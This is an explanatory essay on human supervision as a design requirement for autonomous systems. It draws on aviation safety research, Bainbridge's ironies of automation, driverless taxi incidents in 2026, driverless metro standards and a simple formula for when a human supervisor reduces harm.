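# Human supervision as a design requirement for highly reliable autonomous systems

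## What it means for a person to supervise an autonomous system

A person who supervises an autonomous system is responsible for a machine that can do its task without step-by-step commands. The supervisor may work in a cockpit, a control room or another city, and may watch, advise, correct or stop the machine. Aviation and nuclear power have decades of experience with human supervision. Designers of driverless cars and crewless ships have less, and they often write specifications as if the system will not need a supervisor.

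Much of a supervisor's work is undramatic. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes an airline crew who saw two warning lights come on, one of them for the hydraulic system, which uses pressurised fluid to move parts of the aircraft. The pilots followed the cockpit handbook of checklists and turned off the pump. They then had conflicting readings of normal pressure and no fluid. These did not yet meet the handbook's criteria for a total loss of the system, but the pilots expected one anyway and continued to their destination. When the pressure fell during the descent, they ran the checklist for a lost system and landed.

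The story comes from the crew's report to a safety database, so it relies on their memory. But malfunctions in general are common. Chandra and colleagues cite cockpit audits in which malfunctions posed a threat to managing the flight path on 20% of normal flights.

If a machine flew that aircraft and one person watched it from the ground, would the designers have to provide for what the crew did, or could they rely on it happening without planning for it? Some planners would rather remove the person altogether. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a NASA study of what pilots and controllers do right, notes that accident analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and that planners have used this figure to justify a much smaller human role. The study objects that airlines and regulators record failures in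 detail but barely record routine successes, so any forecast of safety without pilots is incomplete. This is a fair point about the evidence, but it does not establish that pilots prevent more accidents than they cause.

### Automation, autonomy, reliability and safety

The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, uses "automation" broadly, for everything computers and machines can do for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people could do it directly. Autonomy is harder to define. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (2022) distinguishes the two by how well engineers know the domain. When they know it well, they can write procedures that a computer runs as automation. In other domains, a person or machine has to solve problems, which requires autonomy. On this account, a fully autonomous agent, human or machine, exists at most in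 very limited contexts.

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in its task without step-by-step human commands. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses a stricter definition, describing such systems as executing critical functions "without contemporaneous human input or oversight". Taken strictly, this rules out supervised autonomous systems, since a driverless car would stop being autonomous whenever a remote operator monitored it. The looser definition is preferable when supervision is the subject in dispute, because it leaves open whether anyone is supervising.

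Reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. If T is the moment of first failure, reliability over a period t is R(t) = P(T > t). Under this definition, a failure is a departure from the specified function. A system is safe, by contrast, if the risk of harm from it is acceptably low, whether or not the specification mentions that harm.

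If a lift's doors close eight seconds after opening, as its specification requires, every time for twenty years, the lift is about as reliable as a machine can be. The doors will still close on a passenger who steps in at the wrong moment, because the specification doesn't account for passengers in the doorway. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, use a lift as their simplest case of supervision, in which an operator sees someone about to enter and presses the "door open" button. A lift can also be unreliable without being unsafe, since one that breaks down at a floor with its doors open has failed at its function but hurt nobody.

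Resilience is the ability to keep required operations going by adjusting before, during or after expected and unexpected disturbances. Holbrook and colleagues take the idea from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who thinks safety should include making things go right as well as avoiding what goes wrong. A sensor in a lift door makes the lift safer in the one situation its designer foresaw, but an attentive lift operator provides resilience by also coping with others, such as a trapped coat or a confused child.

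### Forms of supervision

A supervisor is a person responsible for watching, advising, correcting or stopping an autonomous system, on site or remotely. The job varies a good deal depending on who has to act first and what the system does when the supervisor does nothing.

| Form of supervision | Who acts first | If the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The machine proposes an action | The action does not happen |
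| Watching, with power to intervene | The machine acts, and the person must spot trouble | The machine carries on |
| Answering only when asked | The machine detects that it needs help | The machine waits or stops safely |
| Managing a fleet | The person decides which machine to attend to | Most machines carry on, and requests queue |

Requiring a supervisor's approval prevents the machine from acting when the supervisor is absent, but it is slow, and useless for a machine that must react in a second. A supervisor who watches the machine has to detect problems, which requires situation awareness: understanding what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor who answers only when asked can look away in the meantime, but is never told about a fault the machine fails to detect.

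In road transport, the third form usually appears as remote assistance, in which a distant person gives advice or confirmation to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the distant person directly controls steering, braking or acceleration. The two need different communication links and skills, so a company that provides one does not automatically provide the other.

Fleet management can combine with any of the other forms. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that one supervisor with one computer may serve many lower-level control systems, and they call this fanning out a proven principle of organisation. They also observe that the supervisor of a complex, partly self-running system cannot be aware of everything at once. They therefore advise that the computer should present only the information a decision needs, alert the supervisor to conditions that may require attention,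 and suggest courses of action or at least lay out the likely results.

### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Sheridan calls the general arrangement supervisory control, by analogy with a manager and staff in an office. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

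Sheridan and Hennessy give a strict and a broad definition of supervision. In the strict sense, one or more people set initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop, meaning that it measures the result of an action and corrects for it, as a thermostat does. In the broad sense, the computer need only turn raw data into an integrated display or a command into detailed control actions, even without immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell whether the computer is closing a loop, because everything they see and do passes through it.

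They divide the human part into a cycle of five steps:

1. Plan what the system should do, including subgoals.
2. Instruct the computer.
3. Monitor the computer's work and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene when the automatic control is not coping.
5. Learn from the experience, so as to plan better.

The steps repeat over different timescales. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner loop. An intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning feeds into planning over a longer period still. Sheridan elsewhere lists six functions, calling the second "programming" and separating diagnosis of a problem from intervention. The separation is useful because a supervisor can be able to stop a system without knowing what has gone wrong.

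People and computers divide the steps differently from plant to plant, and even within one plant. In the nuclear power stations of the early 1980s, electronics triggered the main emergency safeguards for extreme abnormalities. Operators took the follow-up actions and handled less threatening failures entirely themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy recorded a belief of the time that people were far better than any computer at handling nonroutine circumstances, partly because engineers could not write equations or criteria for such circumstances. That judgement is over forty years old and depends on what computers can do, whereas the need for someone to set the goals depends much less on computers' abilities.

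Levels of automation are an attempt to rank such divisions. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels. At the lowest level the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At higher levels it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, and at the highest it acts without regard to the person. For road vehicles, the standards body SAE International uses six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2 the driver must watch the road throughout, at level 3 the driver must take over on request, and at level 4 the vehicle needs no driver within stated limits.

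The scales make it easy to say who has authority, but they show less about whether the person can do what the level requires. A single number also cannot describe a system that operates at different levels for different functions, as the nuclear plant did.

### Operating domain and safe fallback state

The "stated limits" at level 4 are the system's operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. A claim of reliability holds only within that domain, so a car's excellent record on dry city streets does not show how reliably it drives on snow.

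A machine that leaves its domain or develops a fault needs a safe fallback state, which is a condition it can reach by itself that keeps risk acceptably low, such as a car stopped off the road. The term in road vehicle standards is "minimal risk condition". Stopping is not enough by itself, because a car could stop on a railway crossing and be hit by a train.

How much a system needs its supervisor depends largely on whether it has a safe state and how quickly it can reach it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) worked through the cases for industrial plants. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. Manual shutdown is workable if operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they find out what is happening.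 When failures develop within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. Bainbridge advised against building the process if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Bainbridge's argument

Her paper is best known for a broader argument about the person who remains after automation. A designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to eliminate them. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. The designer also cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and may get little support in doing them.

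The person is usually left with two kinds of task: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over when it fails. Taking over is a form of task reallocation, which means moving a task between machine and person, or between people, while the system is operating. It requires manual skill, and Bainbridge points out that this skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have only a beginner's skill. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they should be more skilled and less busy than average.

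Knowledge decays in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would lack them. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who is responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

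"Ironies of Automation" argues that monitoring is harder than it looks. People cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but someone must then notice when the alarm is faulty. Automatic control may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. A company installs the computer because it makes control decisions better than the operator does, so the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

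Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, later called the related trade-off between reliable automation and attentive supervisors the "automation conundrum".

Bainbridge reasoned mainly from process plants, with examples from the flight deck, and relied on studies by others. She explains how supervisors can come to fail, but not how often they do. People who cite her argument tend to leave out that it is strongest where the system depends on a person taking over quickly, and much weaker where the machine can simply stop. She did not recommend giving up on automation. She expected people to stay involved for reasons other than efficiency, such as the cost of automating everything and the public's refusal to accept high-risk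 systems with no human component, and she thought designers should support them properly.

Bainbridge criticized the usual method of function allocation, or deciding which tasks people do, which machines do, and which they share. Designers commonly gave each task to whichever side did it better, using a list of human and machine strengths named after the psychologist Paul Fitts. She agreed with earlier critics that this method ignores how people and machines work together and how the person keeps up skill and motivation.

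### Explicit and implicit human functions

Another weakness of the method is that designers can allocate only the tasks they know about. An explicit human function is work that a specification, procedure or job description assigns to someone. An implicit human function is unassigned work that people do to keep a system safe or running. In the hydraulic failure, turning off the pump was an explicit function, but the crew performed an implicit one when they inferred, before the readings met the handbook's criteria, that the whole system would fail.

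*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the example of a pilot who listened in on the flight attendants' interphone calls. The pilot learned that a passenger was in medical distress and could start thinking about how this might affect the flight. If an airline moved that pilot to a ground station with no connection to the cabin phones, the pilot could no longer do this, even though no one had changed a requirement.

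Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, which is what the procedures contain, from work-as-done, which is what people actually do. Holbrook and colleagues argue that operators have to fill the gaps left by what designers did not identify or consider, and that complex systems have more of these gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and describes human variability as an asset without which few of the field's usual remedies, including training, procedures and automation, would work.

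Not every improvisation is desirable. Holbrook and colleagues note that filling gaps increases workload, performance pressure and exposure to unpredicted outcomes. Some implicit functions exist only because a design is poor, and the design should be repaired. Others may be unnecessary once the machine does the task in another way. A designer who removes the crew can work down a list of their explicit functions and assign each to software or other staff, but the implicit functions are not listed, so by default nobody takes them over.

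## Finding the work people do that no specification lists

Most implicit functions are missing from the list because nobody writes them down at the time. A crew that anticipates a problem and slows down early leaves no record, and seldom thinks of slowing down as something to report.

For their NASA study, Holbrook and colleagues asked twelve air traffic controllers from airport towers about this. All of them had filed incident reports, but none had used one to describe what people did well. They said that adapting to routine disturbances was "what they get paid to do". They expected colleagues to report a success only if it was extraordinary, such as talking a novice pilot through cloud to a landing.

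The forms make this worse. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incident reports, has 14 categories for the type of anomaly, 17 for the primary problem and 16 for contributing problems, but only four for what the controller did about it: issued an advisory, issued a new clearance, provided assistance or separated traffic. When the researchers asked what was missing, the controllers named 16 more actions, including correcting a pilot who had repeated an instruction wrongly, checking what a pilot intended to do, and cancelling a takeoff or landing clearance.

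Analysts can read the same report for errors or for what went right. Jon Holbrook, the cognitive scientist who led the study, gives an example in a set of slides, *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning* (2021). An airliner began to descend by itself and did not respond to the autopilot's control panel. An analyst coding the crew's report for errors would find distraction, high workload and loss of situation awareness. An analyst coding it for what went right would find that the crew had briefed for a possible change of runway, noticed the unwanted descent, and told a controller that they would call back when they had the altitude under control. Both codings are accurate, but the safety databases have a detailed scheme only for errors.

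### What accident data leave out

In its 2016 plan for urban air taxis, Uber noted that pilot error was a leading cause of fatalities and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook and colleagues object that this conclusion assumes pilots make flying less safe.

Deciding whether to remove pilots requires comparing the accident rate with them to the rate without them. The familiar figure that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents gives neither rate, because it is only a share of the accidents that happened. Pilots could contribute to most accidents and still make flying safer, just as a goalkeeper is involved in nearly every goal a football team concedes but the team would do worse without one.

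Holbrook and colleagues illustrate the selection problem with a story about the statistician Abraham Wald. In the Second World War, analysts plotted the bullet holes on returning Allied aircraft and at first assumed that armour should go where the holes clustered. Wald reasoned that it should go where there were none, because aircraft hit in those places had not returned. The analogy is a little awkward, since the analysts saw only the survivors and accident investigators see mostly the losses. But in both cases, people choose which flights to examine based on the outcome, then apply their conclusions to all flights.

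Another gap lies between work-as-imagined and work-as-done, and researchers have measured it in one case. Published arrival routes specify the path, heights and speeds that crews should follow as they descend towards an airport. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% kept fully to the published path and heights, even with an allowance of 300 feet in height and a mile to either side. The reasons can't be determined from the flight tracks. Some crews were perhaps avoiding storms, and some may have been careless. Software that flew the published arrivals exactly would be doing what only about one flight in eight does now, so its designers would want to know why the others deviated.

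### Asking people, then searching the recordings

One way to find implicit functions is to ask the people who perform them, if the question is specific enough. Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport and asked each to describe an unplanned or unexpected event from routine operations. They asked about real events because people tend to answer hypothetical questions by describing the procedure.

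The pilots described listening to other crews' radio calls to learn what lay ahead, and judging from colleagues' voices how stressed or experienced those colleagues were. They changed speed to accommodate other aircraft. Sometimes they put off a decision because acting without a missing piece of information could make things worse. Crews who had hit a bird announced it on the shared radio frequency to warn the crews behind, even though this took effort at a busy moment and didn't help their own flight.

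Nine of the twelve controllers said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure explicitly specified, and seven of those nine said they did so at least once a day. Ten said that they showed resilience at least once in every session at their position. These answers deserve some caution because the controllers averaged 33 years of experience, which made them unrepresentative of controllers in general, and because the researchers had given them a presentation on resilience before asking whether they displayed it.

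Memory is also unreliable, so the team looked for traces of the same behaviour in flight recordings. Pilots had said that they act early to keep time, fuel or room in reserve. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on 1,000 flights, half of which had been going too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down, a common sign of an unstable approach. Throughout each flight, the model scored how likely the aircraft was to be too fast at that height. The researchers then examined flights that had scored high at some point but ended normally.

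In one of them, the crew had selected a higher speed than usual. They reset it, the nose rose slightly, the aircraft slowed and the score fell sharply. In another, the aircraft was descending unusually fast and gaining speed until the pilot eased the descent. These flights are examples, not an estimate of how often pilots prevent trouble. Recordings also cannot show what a pilot was thinking, or whether the speed would have returned to normal without a deliberate correction.

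A simpler search worked better. Before take-off, pilots must move the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range to check them, but they can choose when. In recordings of 980 departures from Barcelona, 48.8% of crews made the check at the right-angle turn onto the taxiway beside the runway. No crew did it before starting to taxi. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that at this turn pilots can see the queue for the runway and have little navigating left to do. Fitting the required check into a quiet moment is a skill that pilots acquire without explicit training.

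Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University have since developed the interview side. Cross and Kiernan (2022), in *Resilience Attributes of Certificated Flight Instructors*, used structured debriefs to collect instructors' accounts of routine flights and coded what the instructors thought and did. Kiernan now leads a joint project with NASA, which the university's president, Barry Butler, describes in Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*. Pilots fly simulator sessions with heavy traffic, shifting winds, weather diversions and turbulence from other aircraft, then watch the video and talk through what they did. The team transcribes the sessions with speech recognition and searches the text for signs of anticipation, planning and coordination. Because the researchers know what problem they set in the simulator, they can compare how different crews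 handled it. Butler gives no results yet, and he is describing his own university's project.

### The estimate of 157,000 interventions per accident

Interviews and recordings show that this work exists. Holbrook has also tried to show how much of it there is. He set out the sum in a 2019 talk, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, as "a thought experiment". It takes four steps:

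1. Boeing's statistics for 2007 to 2016 give 244 million jet departures and 388 accidents.
2. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, that makes about 310.
3. The other 243,999,612 flights ended without an accident. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of them, that makes 48,799,922 flights.
4. Dividing 48,799,922 by 310 gives about 157,400.

| | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
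| Pilots managed a malfunction, or human error played a part | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Neither | 195,199,690 | 78 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 |

The thought experiment had become a firmer claim by 2021, when Holbrook wrote in *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions to Aviation Safety* that the data suggest pilots intervene to keep flights safe over 157,000 times for every time pilot error contributes to an accident.

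The ratio looks more precise than its inputs are. The 20% comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), whose working group drew on audits of 9,155 normal flights worldwide. Trained observers sat in on the flights, so the audits are better evidence than pilots' own reports. But the audits are based on a model of threats and errors, so the 20% may include malfunctions that observers logged as threats but that needed little intervention. The human error figure is a range of 70% to 80% and covers military as well as civil flying. Using 70% would raise the ratio to about 180,000.

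The definition of an accident is also unclear. Holbrook's paper counts an accident as the loss of an aircraft or at least one death. But 388 accidents in 244 million departures is 1.6 per million, and the same paper puts aircraft losses well below one per million. The 388 probably follows the wider definition in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2017), which includes substantial damage. Boeing's list for 2016 includes a case in which an aircraft under tow struck the tail of an airliner waiting to taxi to its gate.

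None of this would change the ratio by a factor of ten. The larger problem is that many of the malfunctions crews handle would not have caused an accident, because they are minor or affect something that has a backup. If every one would have, one airline flight in five would crash without its crew's intervention, which nobody believes.

Suppose a fraction f of these malfunctions would have ended in an accident if nobody had responded. Pilots then averted 157,400 × f accidents for each one in which human error played a part. If f is one in a thousand, that is about 157 accidents averted. If f is one in 157,400, it is exactly one. Nobody has measured f, but this threshold is so low that pilots could well have averted more accidents than those that involved human error, even if nearly all the malfunctions were harmless.

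That still compares pilots with nobody, but a designer who removes the pilot will put software in the cockpit, and software can run many of the checklists. So f should count only the malfunctions that the software would mishandle, and it will shrink as software improves. Removing the pilots would not prevent all 310 accidents either, since human error was often one cause among several, and software has failures of its own.

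The table also omits two large groups of flights. The first is flights on which pilots made a mistake and then corrected it, so pilots may get credit for rescues but no blame for the trouble they caused. The second is flights on which crews dealt with storms, traffic conflicts or sick passengers. The table counts only malfunctions, which understates what crews do. Holbrook's calculation is a good argument against removing pilots based on accident data alone, but it is not an estimate of lives saved, although people now repeat it almost as if it were. Butler cites it with 266 million flights instead of 244 million, which does not fit his own total of nearly 49 million interventions.

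### Seven roles around an autonomous system

Pilots and controllers can describe their work because they are still doing it. The designer of a new machine may have nobody to interview, and needs some other way to think of what people will have to do. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, offer a list. They worked at the University of York and the defence company BAE Systems, and had military drones mostly in mind, but the seven roles apply to most autonomous systems:

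- a safety function, standing by to intervene when problems arise
- a doer of what the machine cannot do, for safety or for the job itself
- a general intelligence, who interprets procedures and improvises when they run out
- a mediator, who explains the machine to other people and other people to the machine
- a maintainer
- a peer, who shares the road, airspace or workplace with the machine
- a rescuer, who retrieves the machine when it gets stuck

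The standby role is the one designers usually remember. Alexander and colleagues complain that designers often forget to show that the person will perform it reliably, and warn against answering every hazard by saying that the operator will prevent it. They recommend starting a safety analysis without any features or operators that are there only for safety, and giving people responsibilities only where the need is clear.

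The maintainer, peer and rescuer are easier to miss, partly because they may not work for the company that runs the machine. Rescue can be dangerous. The York paper mentions a British Army officer who died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed drone. Peers need the machine to be predictable, even if that makes it perform somewhat worse. For example, a car can safely use either side of an empty road, but in traffic it has to keep to the same side as everyone else.

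The general intelligence role is the most outdated. When the paper was published in 2009, software was narrowly specialised and nobody was near a general solution. A designer today should check whether current software can meet each supposed need for human judgement.

The list suggests questions, but the answers have to come from elsewhere, and controlled experiments can miss them. Alexander and colleagues cite research on flight progress strips, which air traffic controllers use to keep track of aircraft. One experiment found few problems when controllers worked without the strips for a short time. A separate qualitative study, which relied on watching controllers at work, found a variety of longer-term uses that the experiment had not addressed.

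### What taxi drivers did besides driving

Driverless taxi companies removed the driver before discovering everything the driver did. A taxi driver's explicit job is to take passengers where they want to go, safely and for a fare. In 2026 several American cities learned what else drivers had been doing, mostly through the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

Human drivers woke passengers who had fallen asleep. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who woke to find firefighters opening the car door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. A remote assistant had tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called the emergency services. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call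 as a possible heart attack. About 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital.

A driver would have resolved most of the other 97% by shouting or shaking the passenger's shoulder. Without a driver, the work falls to a remote assistant, who can only talk to the passenger, and an ambulance crew, which the city pays for. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues that this weakens the company's incentive to fix the problem. But a Waymo manager points out that a taxi driver may not know what to do in a medical emergency. When a passenger gave birth in a San Francisco Waymo in December 2025, the car detected unusual activity and a remote assistant called for help. Nobody can say which arrangement is better for passengers, because taxi firms have never counted how many sleeping passengers their drivers woke, and the driverless companies do not publish their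 figures.

Drivers also got out of the way of ambulances. After a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo picking up a passenger nearby blocked an ambulance, the company and the ambulance service confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). According to a city ambulance commander quoted in the Austin Chronicle, the car stopped in the middle of the street about eight minutes after the first emergency call, and the ambulance had to take another route. In July the US road safety regulator wrote to driverless car companies that some vehicles were driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and cones, and obstructing ambulances. Traffic law explicitly requires drivers to give way to an ambulance, but not to work out from a commotion down the street that ambulances will soon need the road.

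Drivers who are low on charge or fuel also leave a queue while they still can. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a firework display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and tow trucks had to remove them, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people in the area lost phone service, which would also cut a car off from remote assistance. One car drove over a lit firework with passengers inside. A human driver might have got stuck in the same jam, but would probably have driven around the firework.

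In a flood, a driver has to judge whether to go out at all and what to do on meeting water. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Stopping short of floodwater is sensible, and a fallback rule that covers only the car and its passengers would allow it. A human driver would also have noticed the queue building behind and moved to let it through.

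Waymo suspended its service at about 11 that morning. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. Waymo stopped earlier for the next storm. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the company agreed to stop ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides, and the pause began at 4 am on 23 November. Thousands of drivers used to decide for themselves whether to work in bad weather, but now a few people at one company decide for the whole fleet, and the mayor takes an interest. The company can be more consistent than the drivers were, but unless it can tell which streets are flooded, it has to choose between running the service everywhere and stopping it.

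Some of these functions don't need a person. Software can send a car to charge while it still has enough power to get out of a traffic jam. When passengers leave a door open, operators pay nearby gig workers to close it, but a motorised door would cost less. Waking a passenger who ignores the loudspeaker is harder to automate, because somebody may have to touch them.

### Working through a train driver's job

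Metro engineers have tackled the same problem in a better order. IEC 62267, an international standard from 2009, sets safety requirements for driverless urban trains on tracks closed to other traffic, covering the measures needed to make up for the missing driver or attendant. It lists the basic functions of running a train and states, for each grade of automation, whether staff or the technical system is responsible. At the highest grade, where trains run with no staff aboard, the system is responsible for everything except detecting and managing emergencies, which the operator may assign to the system, to staff in the control centre or to both.

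The table applies that division to a driver's job. The first six tasks follow the standard's list. The last two are examples of implicit work, which the standard does not list separately. The right-hand column gives typical arrangements, which differ between metros.

| The driver's task | Who or what takes it over | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe speed and distance | Automatic train control | Maintain it, and run the line when it fails |
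| Watch for people and objects on the track | Barriers and platform doors, or detectors that stop the train | Check the alarm and clear the track |
| Open and close the doors | Automatic door control | Free a jammed door |
| Check that nobody is caught before leaving | Door sensors and interlocks that hold the train | Look at camera pictures and release the train |
| Notice fire, smoke or derailment | Detectors, control-centre staff or both | Confirm the alarm and call the fire service |
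| Answer passengers and evacuate them | Control-centre staff, by intercom and loudspeaker | Travel to the train and lead people out |
| Slow down for someone unsteady at the platform edge | Nobody, unless platform doors remove the danger | Watch the platform, where there are no doors |
| Notice an unfamiliar noise or smell | Nobody, by default | Inspect trains, and follow up passengers' reports |

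Operating train doors involves several tasks, which become apparent when someone tries to reassign the work. Opening and closing the doors is easy to automate. Checking that no coat or child is caught needs different equipment, and a jammed door has to be dealt with by hand, by someone who may be several stations away.

Removing the driver changes evacuation in ways the table does not show. The driver was on the train, knew where it had stopped, and could speak to passengers face to face. Control-centre staff can speak to passengers at once but cannot lead them through a tunnel. The operator therefore has to specify how soon someone will reach a stopped train, which was unnecessary with a driver aboard. Passengers who tire of waiting may open the doors and walk onto the track, so the control centre also needs a way to hold other trains and cut the power.

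A metro can deal with the problem of people on the line largely by keeping them off it. Engineers can fence the track and put doors along the platform, which makes much of the driver's watching unnecessary. A taxi company cannot fence off city streets, so its taxis have to deal with whatever turns up, and their designers have more implicit functions to find.

The noise in the last row matters because a driver who would hear a wheel knocking and mention it at the end of the shift does a small maintenance inspection on every trip, at no extra cost. To keep those inspections without a driver, the operator must fit microphones or pay someone to ride the trains and listen.

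## Calculating what a human supervisor adds to safety

Someone paid to ride the trains and listen will catch some failing wheels, but will also sometimes stop a healthy train in a tunnel because of a harmless noise. Whether the job makes the railway safer depends on how often each happens and how much harm it prevents or causes.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a test of this kind for choosing between a person and an automatic detector. For each candidate, the designer estimates the chance of missing a failure and the chance of a false alarm, puts costs and benefits on wrong and right decisions, and allows for how often failures occur. A supervisor works alongside the machine instead of replacing it, so the sum for supervision is slightly different. It needs five quantities:

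- f, the rate of dangerous machine errors per hour, meaning errors that will cause harm if nobody intervenes (a rate, unlike the fraction f in the sum about airline pilots)
- d, the chance that the supervisor notices such an error in time
- r, the chance that a supervisor who has noticed it responds correctly
- u, the rate of unneeded interventions per hour
- h, the chance that an unneeded intervention causes harm

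With no supervisor, the harm rate is f. A supervisor prevents a share dr of the machine's errors from doing harm and adds some harm through unneeded interventions:

Harm rate with a supervisor = f(1 − dr) + uh

Supervision therefore helps only if fdr, the harm it prevents, exceeds uh, the harm it causes.

Airline crews have sometimes caused harm by intervening. AIA/AECMA's *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (1998), a report by American and European aerospace trade associations, covers accidents and incidents in which an aircraft had a single benign engine malfunction and the pilots handled it wrongly. The malfunction prompted the crew to act but did not cause the harm.

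The formula counts every harm as equal. If a needless stop bruises a passenger and a missed error kills one, the designer should multiply the number of incidents the supervisor prevents and the number they cause by the average severity of each kind. A supervisor may then be worth having even if they cause more incidents than they prevent. The formula also slightly overstates the supervisor's benefit because it leaves out responses that make a real fault worse.

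### Two invented cases

The numbers in this table are invented, and all rates are per hour.

| | Fairly reliable machine | Very reliable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous machine errors, f | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Share the supervisor handles, dr | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Harm from unneeded interventions, uh | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Harm rate without a supervisor | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Harm rate with a supervisor | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

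The first machine makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and its supervisor cuts the harm by 40%. The second makes one in a million hours, and its supervisor multiplies the harm by about eleven. The second supervisor has a lower dr because people watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails, but raising dr would not fix this. Even a supervisor who caught every error (dr = 1) would leave a harm rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate without a supervisor. With dr at 0.2, supervision would break even only if uh fell to a fiftieth of its value.

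The second case is perhaps unfair to the supervisor, because someone who has stopped paying attention will probably also intervene less. If they stop intervening, supervision becomes useless but not harmful. If they only intervene less often, it may still do more harm than good. If dr fell from 0.5 to 0.2 and u fell in the same proportion, uh would be 4 × 10⁻⁶, still twenty times the harm prevented. Designers rarely know how far u will fall, since operators are much more likely to record a machine's faults than a person's needless interventions.

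### Constant monitoring or answering on request

A supervisor who monitors constantly can intervene unnecessarily at any time, even if the machine rarely errs. Constant monitoring therefore suits a machine with a fairly high f. As f falls, the designer has to reduce uh as well, for example by limiting the supervisor to actions that rarely do harm, such as slowing the machine down.

Having the supervisor answer only on request reduces u, because the person is uninvolved most of the time. If this cuts uh for the very reliable machine to 10⁻⁷ and leaves dr at 0.2, the harm rate is 9 × 10⁻⁷, slightly lower than with no supervisor. But d can no longer exceed the share of dangerous errors that the machine itself detects.

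How well a system chooses which cases to send for human review can matter more than how accurate it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as cases pile up and starts approving them without proper thought. Past a certain point, sending this reviewer more cases lets more danger through. That result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire steadily, and the paper has no data from real people to test it.

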